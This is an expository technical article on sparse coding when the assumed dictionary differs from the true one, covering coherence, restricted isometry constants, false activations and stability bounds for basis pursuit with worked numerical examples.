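# Sparse coding with a perturbed or mismatched dictionary

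## What does it mean to code a signal with the wrong dictionary?

Sparse coding is a method in signal processing and statistics for describing a signal (a sound, an image, a row of sensor readings) as a weighted sum of a few elementary patterns chosen from a large stock. Compression formats such as JPEG and MP3 use the same idea. As Davenport, Duarte and colleagues explain in *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, these formats represent a signal in a suitable set of patterns, keep the largest weights and drop the rest. Most of the theory assumes that whoever infers the weights has the exact patterns that produced the signal. In practice people usually have an approximation, and its errors affect the weights they infer.

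### Atoms and codes

Write the signal as a vector y with m entries. The patterns, or atoms, are vectors of length one with m entries each, and they form the n columns of a matrix D, the dictionary. The model is

y = Dx + e.

Here x is the code, with one coefficient for each atom, and e is additive noise, such as noise from a sensor. The support of x is the set of positions where x is nonzero, and x is K-sparse if its support has at most K positions. Engineers who design measurements call D a sensing matrix, and statisticians call it a design matrix.

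The dictionary D usually has more columns than rows. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) describes two ways this happens. Some families of patterns are already too large to be a basis, such as sinusoids at frequencies spaced more finely than a basis needs. In other cases people merge two complete families, because a recording with both clicks and hum needs both spikes and sinusoids for a sparse code. The code is then no longer unique, since some atoms are combinations of others.

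A dictionary small enough to check by hand shows the problem. Take signals with four entries and eight atoms. Four are spikes, s₁ to s₄, each with a single 1 and three zeros. The other four are waves:

- w₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- w₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- w₃ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- w₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The signal y = w₁ can be coded with a 1 on w₁ and zeros elsewhere, or with ½ on every spike and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary linear algebra would return the code with the smallest sum of squares, which is the average of these two. It puts ½ on w₁ and ¼ on each spike, using five nonzero coefficients where one is enough. A sparse coding method therefore has to favor sparsity explicitly.

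### Four ways to infer the code

Trying every possible support is hopeless for all but tiny dictionaries. Four cheaper methods recur throughout the literature on inexact dictionaries.

Basis pursuit, which Chen et al. introduced, minimises the sum of absolute coefficients ‖x‖₁ subject to Dx = y or, with noisy data, to a limit on the reconstruction error ‖Dx − y‖₂. The Lasso instead adds the squared reconstruction error to the ℓ₁ term and minimises ½‖y − Dx‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁ for a chosen weight λ. Both are convex problems, so a solver can reach the global optimum.

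Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the support greedily. At each step it adds the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, the part of the signal still unexplained, and then refits all the chosen coefficients by least squares. Thresholding computes the inner product of every atom with the signal once, keeps the K atoms with the largest absolute values, and fits the signal with those atoms.

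All four methods find the right atom for the signal w₁. Basis pursuit, OMP and thresholding return a coefficient of 1, while the Lasso returns 1 − λ (for λ below 1) because its penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Their results differ on harder signals. Chen and colleagues describe a dictionary of 1,024 atoms and a signal that mixes ten of them equally, on which OMP picks all the other 1,014 atoms before any of the ten. Greedy selection can therefore fail badly even with an exact dictionary.

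### Coherence and the restricted isometry constant

Whether any method can succeed depends on how distinguishable the atoms are. The simplest measure is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. In the small dictionary, the spikes are at right angles to one another and so are the waves, but every spike has inner product ½ or −½ with every wave, so μ = ½. The coherence cannot be lower than the Welch bound √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is about 0.38 for eight atoms in four dimensions.

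Davenport and colleagues give the standard consequence that a signal has at most one K-sparse code if K < ½(1 + 1/μ). With μ = ½ the right-hand side is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only signals made of one atom. Uniqueness does fail at K = 2. The signal (1, 1, 0, 0) equals both s₁ + s₂ and w₁ + w₂, two different 2-sparse codes with the same sum of absolute coefficients, and the data cannot determine which one generated it.

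A finer measure is the restricted isometry constant δ_K. It is the smallest number such that

(1 − δ_K)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Dx‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_K)‖x‖₂²

for every K-sparse x. A small δ_K means that any K atoms behave almost like perpendicular axes. In the example, put coefficients 1 and 1 on s₁ and w₁. The code has squared length 2 and the signal has squared length 3, a factor of 1.5. With coefficients 1 and −1 the factor is 0.5. No pair of atoms does worse, so δ₂ = 0.5. For three atoms the constant rises to about 0.71, and for four it reaches 1, because s₁ + s₂ − w₁ − w₂ = 0: a nonzero code that produces no signal at all.

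Coherence is easy to compute because it only involves pairs of atoms. Computing the restricted isometry constant requires checking every set of K atoms, and a dictionary of 512 atoms has about 3 × 10²⁰ such sets at K = 10. People therefore often use coherence to bound the constant. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives the usual link for unit-length atoms, δ = (K − 1)μ. For the small dictionary, this is exact at K = 2 but already useless at K = 3, where it gives 1 against a true value of 0.71. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) explains that the bound ignores cancellations among the inner products, so a dictionary's true constant can be much smaller than its coherence suggests.

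### The extra noise term

Now suppose that the person inferring the code does not have D. They have an assumed dictionary D̂ = D + E, where E is the dictionary error. Replacing D by D̂ − E in the model gives

y = D̂x − Ex + e.

Seen through the assumed dictionary, the same code x is still there, but the data carry a second disturbance, −Ex. Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, call this multiplicative noise, and remarked at the time that they could find practically no earlier research on errors in the matrix, as opposed to errors in the measurements. (Conventions for the sign vary. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse Recovery with Perturbed Dictionary* (2011) has y = (A + E)x + e, with A the matrix in hand and A + E the true one. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

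Folding −Ex into e is a mistake, and the small dictionary can illustrate why. Suppose one atom is slightly off, so that the assumed dictionary contains (0.98, 0.199, 0, 0) instead of s₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), while the other seven atoms are exact. E then has a single nonzero column, of length 0.2.

The term Ex has length 0.6 if the true code has a coefficient of 3 on s₁, and length 6 if the coefficient is 30. Suppose there is also additive noise of length 0.3. Making the signal ten times stronger cuts the additive noise from 10 per cent of the signal to 1 per cent, but the multiplicative noise, Ex, stays at 20 per cent. Herman and Needell (2010), in *Mixed Operators in Compressed Sensing*, single this out as the fundamental difference between the two kinds of noise. Strengthening the signal, the usual remedy for a poor signal-to-noise ratio, therefore only increases the absolute error caused by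 a wrong dictionary.

Ex also depends on which atoms are active. A signal built from s₃ and w₂ does not use the faulty column, so Ex is exactly zero. A signal built from s₁ gets the full error, always along the same line. Averaging a thousand measurements of the same signal would shrink e but leave Ex unchanged.

The error Ex caused by the wrong dictionary remains even when the additive noise e is zero. Herman and Strohmer checked this by simulation, using random dictionaries with 128 rows and 512 columns. They generated signals without additive noise, then ran basis pursuit with a randomly perturbed copy of the dictionary. For codes with ten nonzero coefficients, dictionary errors of 1, 5 and 10 per cent led to average relative errors in the recovered code of 0.97, 4.9 and 9.7 per cent. The simulation shows that clean measurements do not compensate for a wrong dictionary, though recovery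 bounds are needed to establish how far this proportionality is guaranteed.

Basis pursuit with noisy data needs a tolerance, which limits how large the misfit may be. For additive noise, one can often estimate this limit from the instrument. It is harder to set for the error Ex, because the size of Ex depends on the unknown x.

### Measuring the dictionary error

There is no single number for how wrong a dictionary is, and different literatures have settled on different ones.

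Herman and Strohmer use the relative spectral norm, ‖E‖₂/‖D‖₂. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector of length one, so this ratio compares the most that E can stretch such a vector with the most that D can. Since a K-sparse code involves only K columns, they also define a restricted version, ‖E‖₂^(K)/‖D‖₂^(K), where the superscript means the largest spectral norm over all submatrices of K columns. This version fits sparse coding better but is extremely hard to compute, for the same reason that δ_K is, so in practice ‖E‖₂, which is an upper bound on ‖E‖₂^(K), often replaces it.

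When each entry of the matrix is recorded separately, the natural measure of error is the largest absolute value of any entry of E. Research on learned dictionaries tends to measure the error for each atom. Pali, Ruetz and Schnass, in *Average performance of OMP and Thresholding under dictionary mismatch*, use the largest column distance ‖d̂_j − d_j‖₂ over all atoms. Others report the angle θ between an atom and its estimate, or the cosine of that angle.

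For atoms of unit length the last two carry the same information. Expanding the square gives ‖d̂ − d‖₂² = 2 − 2 cos θ, and hence

‖d̂ − d‖₂ = 2 sin(θ/2).

A column distance of ε thus corresponds to a cosine of 1 − ε²/2. The tilted spike above has a column distance of 0.2, a cosine of 0.98 and an angle of about 11.5 degrees. It is worth doing the conversion whenever someone quotes a cosine, because cosines near 1 flatter. A cosine of 0.99 means an angle of 8 degrees and an error vector 14 per cent as long as the atom. At 0.9 the angle is 26 degrees and the error vector is 45 per cent as long. (The conversion needs both vectors to have unit length. An instrument whose gain is 5 per cent too high lengthens an atom without turning it, and the angle misses that entirely.)

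The other measures do not convert so neatly, and they can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders. One example uses signals with 101 entries and a dictionary D of 400 atoms, made of four orthonormal bases for the first 100 coordinates, so no atom uses the last coordinate. One of the bases consists of spikes, and the spectral norm of D is 2. In one faulty copy of D, a single spike points along the unused coordinate, while the other 399 atoms are exact. In a second faulty copy, every atom tilts very slightly toward the unused coordinate, as it might if a sensor had a constant offset.

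| Measure of error | One atom replaced | All 400 atoms tilted the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spectral norm | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Spectral norm of the worst four columns of E | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Largest column distance | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Largest angle | 90° | 5.7° |
| Largest entry | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The tilted dictionary is worse than the other by relative spectral norm, with an error as large as the dictionary itself, but much better by every other measure in the table. The norm of E is large, about 0.1 × √400 = 2, because 400 small errors in the same direction add up. A code that used all 400 atoms at once could have an error that large, but a 4-sparse code can't, because four errors of length 0.1 add up to at most 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 per unit of code length. In general, ‖E‖₂^(K) is at most √K times the column distance. If the 400 tilts had pointed in independent random directions, the norm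 of E would have been roughly 0.3, with the same column distance.

Which number to prefer depends on the signals. A dictionary with one bad atom in place of a spike is perfect for signals that never use that spike and useless for signals that always use it. No summary over all the atoms will distinguish the two cases.

The direction of an error also matters for single atoms. An error that pushes one atom toward another is more harmful than an equally large error that doesn't, because it makes the two atoms easier to confuse. Pali and her co-authors track this with a separate parameter ν, the largest absolute inner product between any assumed atom and any atom's error vector. For moderate errors, ν is at most about the column distance ε. For random errors, it is around ε√(log n/m), which is about a fifth of ε for 256 atoms in 128 dimensions.

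D̂ can be well behaved even when E is large. Herman and Strohmer point out that some nonzero errors leave the restricted isometry constant unchanged. Rotating all the atoms together is one example, because it preserves every inner product between them. So low coherence or a small δ_K shows that an assumed dictionary is workable, but not that it generated the data.

### Where the error comes from

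The best-studied source of mismatch is the discretisation of continuous parameters. Atoms often depend on a continuous quantity such as frequency or direction, and the usual way to get a finite dictionary is to lay a grid over it. However, Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010) argue in *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing* that no real physical field is sparse in a basis fixed beforehand. The error this grid introduces is called basis mismatch, and Nichols, Oh and Willett (2014) warn in *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search* that even small deviations from the exact model can greatly increase the estimation error.

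Miscalibrated instruments produce a different kind of error, in which the design is correct but the hardware or handling departs from it. Herman and Needell cite genetic screening, where human error in pipetting DNA samples introduces an error of about 3 per cent (one standard deviation) into the sensing matrix.

In regression, the columns of D are covariates, such as blood pressure or income. Measurement error in the covariates is therefore error in the dictionary, a setting that statisticians call errors-in-variables.

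The remaining source of mismatch is learning the dictionary from data. When the atoms can't be specified in advance, an algorithm estimates them from many example signals. Pali and her co-authors note that both its initial guess and its later updates can be quite far from the dictionary that generated the signals. Sparse autoencoders trained on neural network activations also learn their dictionaries from examples.

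Before computing E for a learned dictionary, we have to decide which learned atom estimates which true one, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with the other three sources. Swapping s₁ and s₂ in the small dictionary gives two columns of E a length of 1.41, even though the dictionary still contains the same eight atoms. Replacing w₁ by −w₁ gives a column distance of 2, the largest possible, but only changes a sign in the code. The data cannot determine the order or signs of the atoms. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) proves that, under conditions on the dictionary and with sufficiently varied codes, the data determine the atoms up to noise, a reordering and a rescaling of each. If the atoms have unit length, the rescaling can only change their signs.

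The sensible procedure is therefore to pair the atoms first, choosing the order and signs that make them agree as closely as possible, and then measure E. In their experiments, Pali and colleagues count a true atom as found if its inner product with some learned atom has an absolute value of at least 0.99, so the sign doesn't matter. They report similar results with a threshold of 0.90, which suggests that their runs either recovered an atom closely or missed it altogether. A missed atom has no partner and so no meaningful column of E, which means that averaging the column distance over only the found atoms makes the dictionary look better than it is.

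## What happens to the code when an atom points slightly the wrong way?

Start with a signal made of one atom and no additive noise, y = xd. The assumed dictionary does not contain d. In its place it has d̂, also of length one, at an angle θ to d. The best fit with d̂ alone is the projection of y onto it, which gives the coefficient

d̂ᵀy = x cos θ.

The residual, y − (x cos θ)d̂, is at right angles to d̂ and has length |x| sin θ.

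If the true coefficient on s₁ in the tilted spike example is 3, the signal is (3, 0, 0, 0). The assumed atom is still (0.98, 0.199, 0, 0), so the fitted coefficient is 2.94 and the residual is (0.119, −0.585, 0, 0), of length 0.6. The coefficient is 2 per cent too small, but the residual is 20 per cent as long as the signal.

When an atom is off by a small angle θ, its coefficient shrinks by a fraction of about θ²/2, but the residual grows in proportion to θ. Halving the angle therefore quarters the coefficient's loss but only halves the residual. The table gives both for a true coefficient of 1, where energy means squared length.

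| Cosine similarity | Angle | Fitted coefficient | Residual length | Residual energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.99 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.98 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.90 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.70 | 71% | 51% |

When the cosine between the assumed atom and the true one is 0.7, the assumed atom misses more of the signal's energy than it captures. Pali and colleagues use two cosine thresholds for counting an atom as found, and an atom that just meets the looser one, 0.90, still misses 19 per cent of the energy.

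It helps to turn the geometry around and describe the true atom from the assumed one:

d = cos θ d̂ + sin θ u,

where u has length one and is at right angles to d̂. Pali and colleagues build the faulty atoms for their simulations in the same way, from a cosine part along the true atom and a sine part in a random perpendicular direction. The direction u made no difference to the table, because there was only one atom to fit. With more atoms it matters a great deal.

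### Several active atoms with a known support

Suppose that someone tells us the support S, so that only the coefficients are unknown. Write D̂_S for the assumed atoms on the support, and E_S for their errors. If the assumed atoms are linearly independent, least squares computes the coefficients by applying the pseudoinverse

D̂_S⁺ = (D̂_SᵀD̂_S)⁻¹D̂_Sᵀ

to the signal. Without additive noise the signal is y = (D̂_S − E_S)x, where x now holds only the active coefficients. Since D̂_S⁺D̂_S is the identity matrix, the fitted code is

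x̂ = x − D̂_S⁺E_S x.

Additive noise would contribute another term, D̂_S⁺e. Herman and Strohmer use this least-squares fit on the correct support as their benchmark for basis pursuit, reasoning that in general no recovery method can do better.

The formula puts the whole error into one term, and that term hides three different effects. To separate them, write every true atom as above, with its own angle θ_j and direction u_j. The signal becomes

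y = Σ x_j cos θ_j d̂_j + Σ x_j sin θ_j u_j.

The first sum is shrinkage, with each coefficient multiplied by the cosine for its atom. The second sum contains what each tilted atom misses on its own, which least squares splits into two parts. The part that the active atoms can represent together changes their coefficients, which is transfer. The rest is the unexplained residual.

In the small dictionary, tilting an atom can leave a residual or change another atom's coefficient, even when the cosine between the true and assumed atoms is the same. Let the signal be 3s₁ + s₂, with s₂ exact in the assumed dictionary. If the assumed s₁ tilts toward s₃, as (0.98, 0, 0.199, 0), the fit gives coefficients of 2.94 and 1 and a residual of length 0.6. If it tilts toward s₂ with the same cosine, the fit gives 3.06 and 0.39, and the residual is zero.

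The second result is more worrying because the reconstruction is perfect but the coefficient of s₂ is 61 per cent too small, even though that atom is correct. Its neighbour's coefficient is slightly too large, because transfer adds more than shrinkage removes. A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, even when the support is correct.

Transfer gets worse when the active atoms are nearly parallel. Take two assumed atoms with inner product ρ, the second of them exact, and let the true first atom lean toward the second at a cosine of 0.98 from its estimate. The leftover has length sin θ and is at right angles to d̂₁. To build it, least squares needs sin θ/√(1 − ρ²) of the second atom, and has to subtract ρ times that amount from the first. For the signal y = d₁, whose correct code is 1 and 0, the fit gives:

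| Inner product ρ | Coefficient on first atom | Coefficient on second atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.41 |

The residual is zero in every row. In the last row, the two assumed atoms are only 8.1 degrees apart, less than the 11.5-degree tilt, so the true atom lies beyond the second assumed atom and the first coefficient has the wrong sign.

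Statisticians know the factor 1/√(1 − ρ²) as the square root of the variance inflation factor, and Stewart (1987), in *Collinearity and Least Squares Regression*, calls such quantities collinearity indices. Sundberg (2002), in *Collinearity*, describes the usual complaint, that least-squares coefficients become unstable when variables are close to linearly related. Most people meet the factor as an amplifier of additive noise. Stewart's point is that it also amplifies errors in the regression variables themselves, which here are the atoms. (How far the amplification can go over all possible supports is a matter for worst-case bounds.)

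### When the support is unknown

When the support is known, whatever the active atoms can't represent stays in the residual. A method that must also find the support can use any other atom in the dictionary to fit that residual, and it will use some of them if it rewards a close fit. This produces false activations, which are nonzero coefficients on atoms that played no part in generating the signal. Leakage is the spread of one true component over several assumed atoms.

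When the signal is 3s₁ and the assumed spike is (0.98, 0.199, 0, 0), with the other seven atoms exact, OMP picks the tilted spike first and leaves the residual (0.119, −0.585, 0, 0). Its inner products with the remaining atoms have absolute values of 0.59 for s₂, 0.35 for w₃ and w₄, 0.23 for w₁ and w₂, and zero for the other two spikes. If OMP continues, it adds s₂ and ends with coefficients of 3.06 and −0.61, which reproduce the signal exactly.

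Basis pursuit, when required to reproduce the signal exactly, instead returns 2.54 on the tilted spike and 0.51 on each of w₃ and w₄. It chooses this code because it minimises the sum of absolute values, which is 3.56 here and 3.67 for the OMP code. Both methods are working correctly, but they minimise different quantities, so the same tilt produces false activations on different atoms. Which atoms are falsely activated therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

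A method avoids false activations only if it has a setting that makes it leave part of the signal unexplained. For OMP, this is a limit on the number of atoms or a tolerance for the residual. Stopping after one atom would have given the tilted spike a coefficient of 2.94 and activated no other atoms. For the Lasso, the setting is the penalty weight λ. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012), which studies how a Lasso code changes when the dictionary is perturbed, relies on the condition that an unused atom stays out of the code as long as its inner product with the residual is below λ in absolute value.

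### An illustration with random directions

The small dictionary exaggerates the problem, because in four dimensions any leftover has to point fairly close to some atom. The problem is milder in high dimensions. An idealized example has 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, with 64 of them active, each with a coefficient of 1. Each assumed atom has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one. All the directions, including those of the tilts, are random and independent.

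The leftover from each active atom has length 0.436. The 64 leftovers are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their squared lengths approximately add, and the combined leftover has a length of about √64 × 0.436 ≈ 3.49.

The next step is to find how closely an inactive atom can line up with this leftover by chance. A textbook result is that two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of order 1/√d, here 1/64 (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves more precisely that, as the dimension grows, the angles between many such vectors follow a normal distribution around 90 degrees with a spread of about 1/√d radians.

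With 65,536 candidates, the typical inner product matters less than the largest. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the bound: the expected maximum of n normal variables with standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln n), whether or not they are independent. Here that is √(2 ln 65,536)/64, or about 0.074. The largest spurious inner product is then about

3.49 × 0.074 ≈ 0.26,

roughly a quarter of a true coefficient.

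The bound is slightly high, and the typical maximum would be nearer 0.24. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a simulation of 100,000 pairs of random vectors in 3,072 dimensions, in which the smallest angle was 85.29 degrees, a cosine of 0.082. The same formula gives 0.087 for that case, which is also slightly high.

So no false atom comes close to the true ones, whose fitted coefficients are around 0.9. But many inactive atoms correlate weakly with the residual. About 16 have inner products with it above 0.2 in absolute value, and more than 4,000 exceed 0.1. To exclude them all, the Lasso would need a λ of about 0.3, a little more than 0.26 because the penalty shrinks the true coefficients, which enlarges the residual. It would then return about 0.6 for coefficients that should be 1. With the exact dictionary and no noise, λ could be close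 to zero.

Trying to fit the leftover instead doesn't work, because the best single atom removes only about 0.074², or half a per cent, of its energy. Halving that energy takmore than a hundred false atoms, for a signal that has 64 true ones, yet each false atom improves the fit. Cai and colleagues describe the same problem in regression, where the estimated noise level is too low if an algorithm has picked a variable to predict the noise.

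Thresholding compares each atom with the whole signal rather than with a residual. The signal's length is about 8 with or without the tilts, so a random inactive atom can score up to about 0.59 in either case. The tilts narrow the gap between active and inactive atoms by lowering the active atoms' average score from 1 to 0.9.

The estimate of 0.26 is the product √K sin θ √(2 ln n/m), where K is the number of active atoms, each with a coefficient of 1. Four times as many active atoms would double the estimate, and a cos θ of 0.99 would reduce it to 0.08. Doubling the number of atoms in the dictionary, n, hardly changes it, because n only enters through the square root of a logarithm. The dimension m matters much more. According to Cai and colleagues, chance alone can produce an inner product as large as 0.615 among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions.

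All of this depends on the tilts being random. If one active atom's leftover points in exactly the same direction as an inactive atom, their inner product is 0.436, compared with 0.032 for the best of 65,536 random atoms. The fit then represents the entire leftover with a single false coefficient, nearly half the size of the active atom's coefficient, and leaves no residual from the active atom.

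Leaks toward the same atom also add up differently from leaks in random directions. If eight active atoms leak toward one inactive atom, and their coefficients have the same sign, the false coefficient is 8 × 0.436, or about 3.5, which is larger than any true coefficient in the signal. Eight random leaks would have a combined length of only 1.2, spread thinly over thousands of atoms. The cosine similarity is 0.9 in both cases, so even an accurate list of cosines is not enough to predict which false activations will appear. Theorems about support recovery treat random and aligned errors separately for the same reason.

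### Why more signals do not average the error away

Repeating a measurement does not change the error Ex. Collecting new signals with the same support S does not help either, because the matrix D̂_S⁺E_S is the same for all of them. If a signal's only nonzero coefficient is 3 on s₁, the estimated coefficient is always 2.94 and the residual always points in the same direction.

Estimates in a misspecified model converge to what econometricians call pseudo-true values, which minimise the fitting criterion over the whole population and often differ from the quantities of interest (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026, *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*). In the single-atom case, the pseudo-true coefficient is x cos θ, which gives the best fit using d̂, but the quantity of interest is x, the coefficient on d.

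*On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) works through a regression that has the same algebra. The outcome depends on covariates W and also on variables Z, with coefficients γ₀, which the analyst has left out. Least squares settles on the true coefficients plus

E[WWᵀ]⁻¹E[WZᵀ]γ₀

Regressing on W while omitting Z, whose coefficient is γ₀, gives the textbook omitted-variable bias E[WWᵀ]⁻¹E[WZᵀ]γ₀, where E[·] is a population average. If the assumed atoms replace W, the columns of the dictionary error replace Z, and −x replaces γ₀, the formula becomes −D̂_S⁺E_S x. Coding with a wrong dictionary therefore amounts to a regression that omits the dictionary's errors. More data, whether observations in regression or signals in sparse coding, does not remove the bias.

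A false coefficient caused by atom j is proportional to x_j. If x_j is positive as often as negative, the false coefficient averages to zero across signals, but its size in each signal is unchanged. Someone examining the false atom would find it active whenever atom j is, and might reasonably conclude that the signals contain two related patterns when they contain one.

In *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) compute codes from an approximate dictionary. Their noise depends on the dictionary estimate, whereas the usual statistical analysis assumes independent noise, so they use guarantees for the Lasso that hold for any fixed disturbance. If the true coefficients can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the code is sparse enough, thresholding the Lasso's output removes the bias and recovers the exact code from an inexact dictionary,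 much as one would round 0.9 to 1. Few applications have this prior knowledge of the coefficients.

A better solver offers limited help because it finds a better code for the wrong atoms. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found this for sparse autoencoders on synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Careful inference barely improved recovery with the learned dictionary, while the same procedure was nearly perfect with the true dictionary. The evidence from real networks is more mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) agrees that the learned directions set the limit, but cites an experiment on the language model Pythia-160M in which slower, more careful inference improved scores on probing and intervention tests.

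## How large can the coefficient error become?

If you know E, you can compute the coefficient error exactly. Usually you know at most how large E is, so you need to know the largest coefficient error that any E of that size can cause when the support is unknown. Herman and Strohmer bounded this error for basis pursuit by first bounding how much E can degrade the dictionary's restricted isometry constant, then treating Ex as additional noise.

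### The restricted isometry constant of the assumed dictionary

Write ε_K for the restricted relative error ‖E‖₂^(K)/‖D‖₂^(K). If D has the constant δ_K, then the constant δ̂_K of D̂ = D + E satisfies

δ̂_K ≤ (1 + δ_K)(1 + ε_K)² − 1.

The proof mostly uses the triangle inequality. For any K-sparse x of length one, ‖D̂x‖₂ is at most ‖Dx‖₂ + ‖Ex‖₂. The first term is at most √(1 + δ_K). The second is at most ‖E‖₂^(K), which equals ε_K‖D‖₂^(K) and is therefore at most ε_K√(1 + δ_K). Adding these bounds and squaring gives ‖D̂x‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_K)(1 + ε_K)².

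In the other direction, ‖D̂x‖₂ is at least √(1 − δ_K) − ε_K√(1 + δ_K). A line of algebra shows that the square of this falls short of 1 by no more than the upper bound exceeds it, so the same constant covers both sides. (Herman and Strohmer use (1 − δ_K)(1 − ε_K)² as the lower bound, which is slightly too generous, because E can act on exactly the direction that D stretches least. The theorem survives.)

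Equality holds when E is a positive multiple of D. Every assumed atom then points in exactly the right direction but is slightly too long, and dividing the dictionary by a single number corrects this. The error that increases the constant most therefore does little harm to the code.

### The stability theorem

Suppose that x is exactly K-sparse, that the additive noise is at most a fraction ε_e of the clean signal Dx, and that

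δ_2K < √2/(1 + ε_2K)² − 1.

The subscript is 2K because the difference between two K-sparse codes can have 2K nonzero entries. Run basis pursuit with D̂, allowing a misfit ‖D̂z − y‖₂ of at most

η = (κε_K + ε_e)‖Dx‖₂, where κ = √((1 + δ_K)/(1 − δ_K)).

Then the code x̂ that it returns satisfies ‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₁η, where

C₁ = 4√(1 + δ̂)/(1 − (√2 + 1)δ̂)

and δ̂ stands for the inflated constant (1 + δ_2K)(1 + ε_2K)² − 1.

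Herman and Strohmer prove this by showing that the true code is feasible and that no feasible code with a smaller ℓ₁ norm can be far from it. The residual of the true code is D̂x − y = Ex − e. The ratio ‖Ex‖₂/‖Dx‖₂ is at most ε_K‖D‖₂^(K)/√(1 − δ_K), which is at most κε_K, so the true code lies within the tolerance η. The returned code does too, so D̂(x̂ − x) has length at most 2η.

The last step follows Emmanuel Candès's proof for exact dictionaries. Since ‖x̂‖₁ is no larger than ‖x‖₁, any nonzero entries of x̂ outside the true support must be offset by an equal or larger reduction in ℓ₁ norm on the support. The difference x̂ − x is therefore concentrated mostly on a few positions. D̂ roughly preserves the length of such vectors, so if D̂(x̂ − x) is short, x̂ − x is short too.

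The condition on δ_2K limits the dictionary error. Since δ_2K cannot be negative, (1 + ε_2K)² must be below √2, so ε_2K must be below 2^(1/4) − 1, about 0.19, even if all the atoms are perpendicular. The limit falls to 0.134 when δ_2K = 0.1, to 0.086 when it is 0.2, and to zero when it is 0.414. Below the limit, E stretches every 2K-sparse vector by less than D does. Any 2K assumed atoms are therefore linearly independent, so two different K-sparse codes can't produce the same signal through D̂.

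This requirement is strict for atoms of unit length. A single column of E counts as a submatrix, so every assumed atom must lie within 0.19 of the true one, which means a cosine similarity above 0.982. The tilted spike in the small dictionary, at 0.98, fails. The requirement is strict partly because the proof uses Candès's condition, δ_2K < √2 − 1. Brugiapaglia and Adcock (2017), in *Robustness to unknown error in sparse regularization*, cite a sharp condition for stable recovery, δ_2K < 1/√2. Combined with the inflation formula, it raises the allowed distance to about 0.31 and lowers the required cosine similarity to about 0.95, which still excludes an atom at 0.9.

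### What the bound is worth in numbers

Herman and Strohmer give an example of a dictionary with δ_2K = 0.100 and a relative error of 5 per cent. The inflated constant is 1.1 × 1.05² − 1 = 0.213, and C₁ rises from 5.53 to 9.06. The table extends their example to other relative errors. The last column gives the upper bound on ‖x̂ − x‖₂/‖x‖₂ without additive noise, assuming ε_K = ε_2K.

| Dictionary error | Bound on δ̂_2K | C₁ | Bound on the relative code error |
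|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5.53 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.122 | 6.01 | 7% |
| 5% | 0.213 | 9.06 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.331 | 23.0 | 266% |
| 13% | 0.405 | 204 | about 3,100% |

A method that always returned zeros would have a relative error of 100 per cent. The theorem's error bound exceeds 100 per cent once the dictionary error passes about 7 per cent, roughly half the maximum the theorem allows.

For comparison, least squares on the correct support would be off by at most 6 per cent in the 5 per cent row. Herman and Strohmer stress that both bounds are constant multiples of the same noise level, κε_K + ε_e, and call the basis pursuit figure the "worst, of the worst-case". So I'd read the theorem more for its form than for its constants. For small dictionary errors, the code error grows in proportion to ε, and it vanishes when ε and the additive noise do.

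Their simulation fits that form well. At K = 10, the average code error was almost the same percentage as the matrix error. They ran 100 trials at each sparsity level from 1 to 64, with a new 128 × 512 Gaussian matrix each time, and the two errors stayed proportional for K up to about 30.

The theorem doesn't cover the matrices in this simulation, although the paper presents the results as essentially confirming it. A typical set of 20 columns from such a matrix stretches the squared length of some vector by a factor of about 1.8, so δ₂₀ is at least 0.8, about twice the limit of 0.414 for an exact dictionary. Even pairs of columns probably exceed the limit, partly because random Gaussian columns differ in length. The simulation is instead evidence that the proportionality extends well beyond the conditions under which it has been proved here, at least for random errors.

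### Codes that are only approximately sparse

Real codes are usually compressible, with K large coefficients (the head) and many small ones (the tail) that fall off quickly, rather than exactly K nonzero entries. The bound for these codes has a second term, C₀‖x_tail‖₁/√K, and in the 5 per cent example C₀ rises from 2.75 to 4.47. The theorem also requires the tail to be small compared with the head, which Herman and Strohmer expect to hold comfortably for reasonably compressible signals.

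The tolerance also has to grow. Its formula includes the full spectral norm of E because the tail can involve all the columns of E, while the head involves only K of them.

In the earlier dictionary, all 400 atoms tilt by 0.1 toward the same unused coordinate, so a code with four coefficients of 1 and the rest zero has an Ex of length about 0.4. Giving each of the other 396 atoms a coefficient of 0.001 lengthens Ex by about 10 per cent, although those coefficients hold only about 0.01 per cent of the code's energy.

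### Distance is not support

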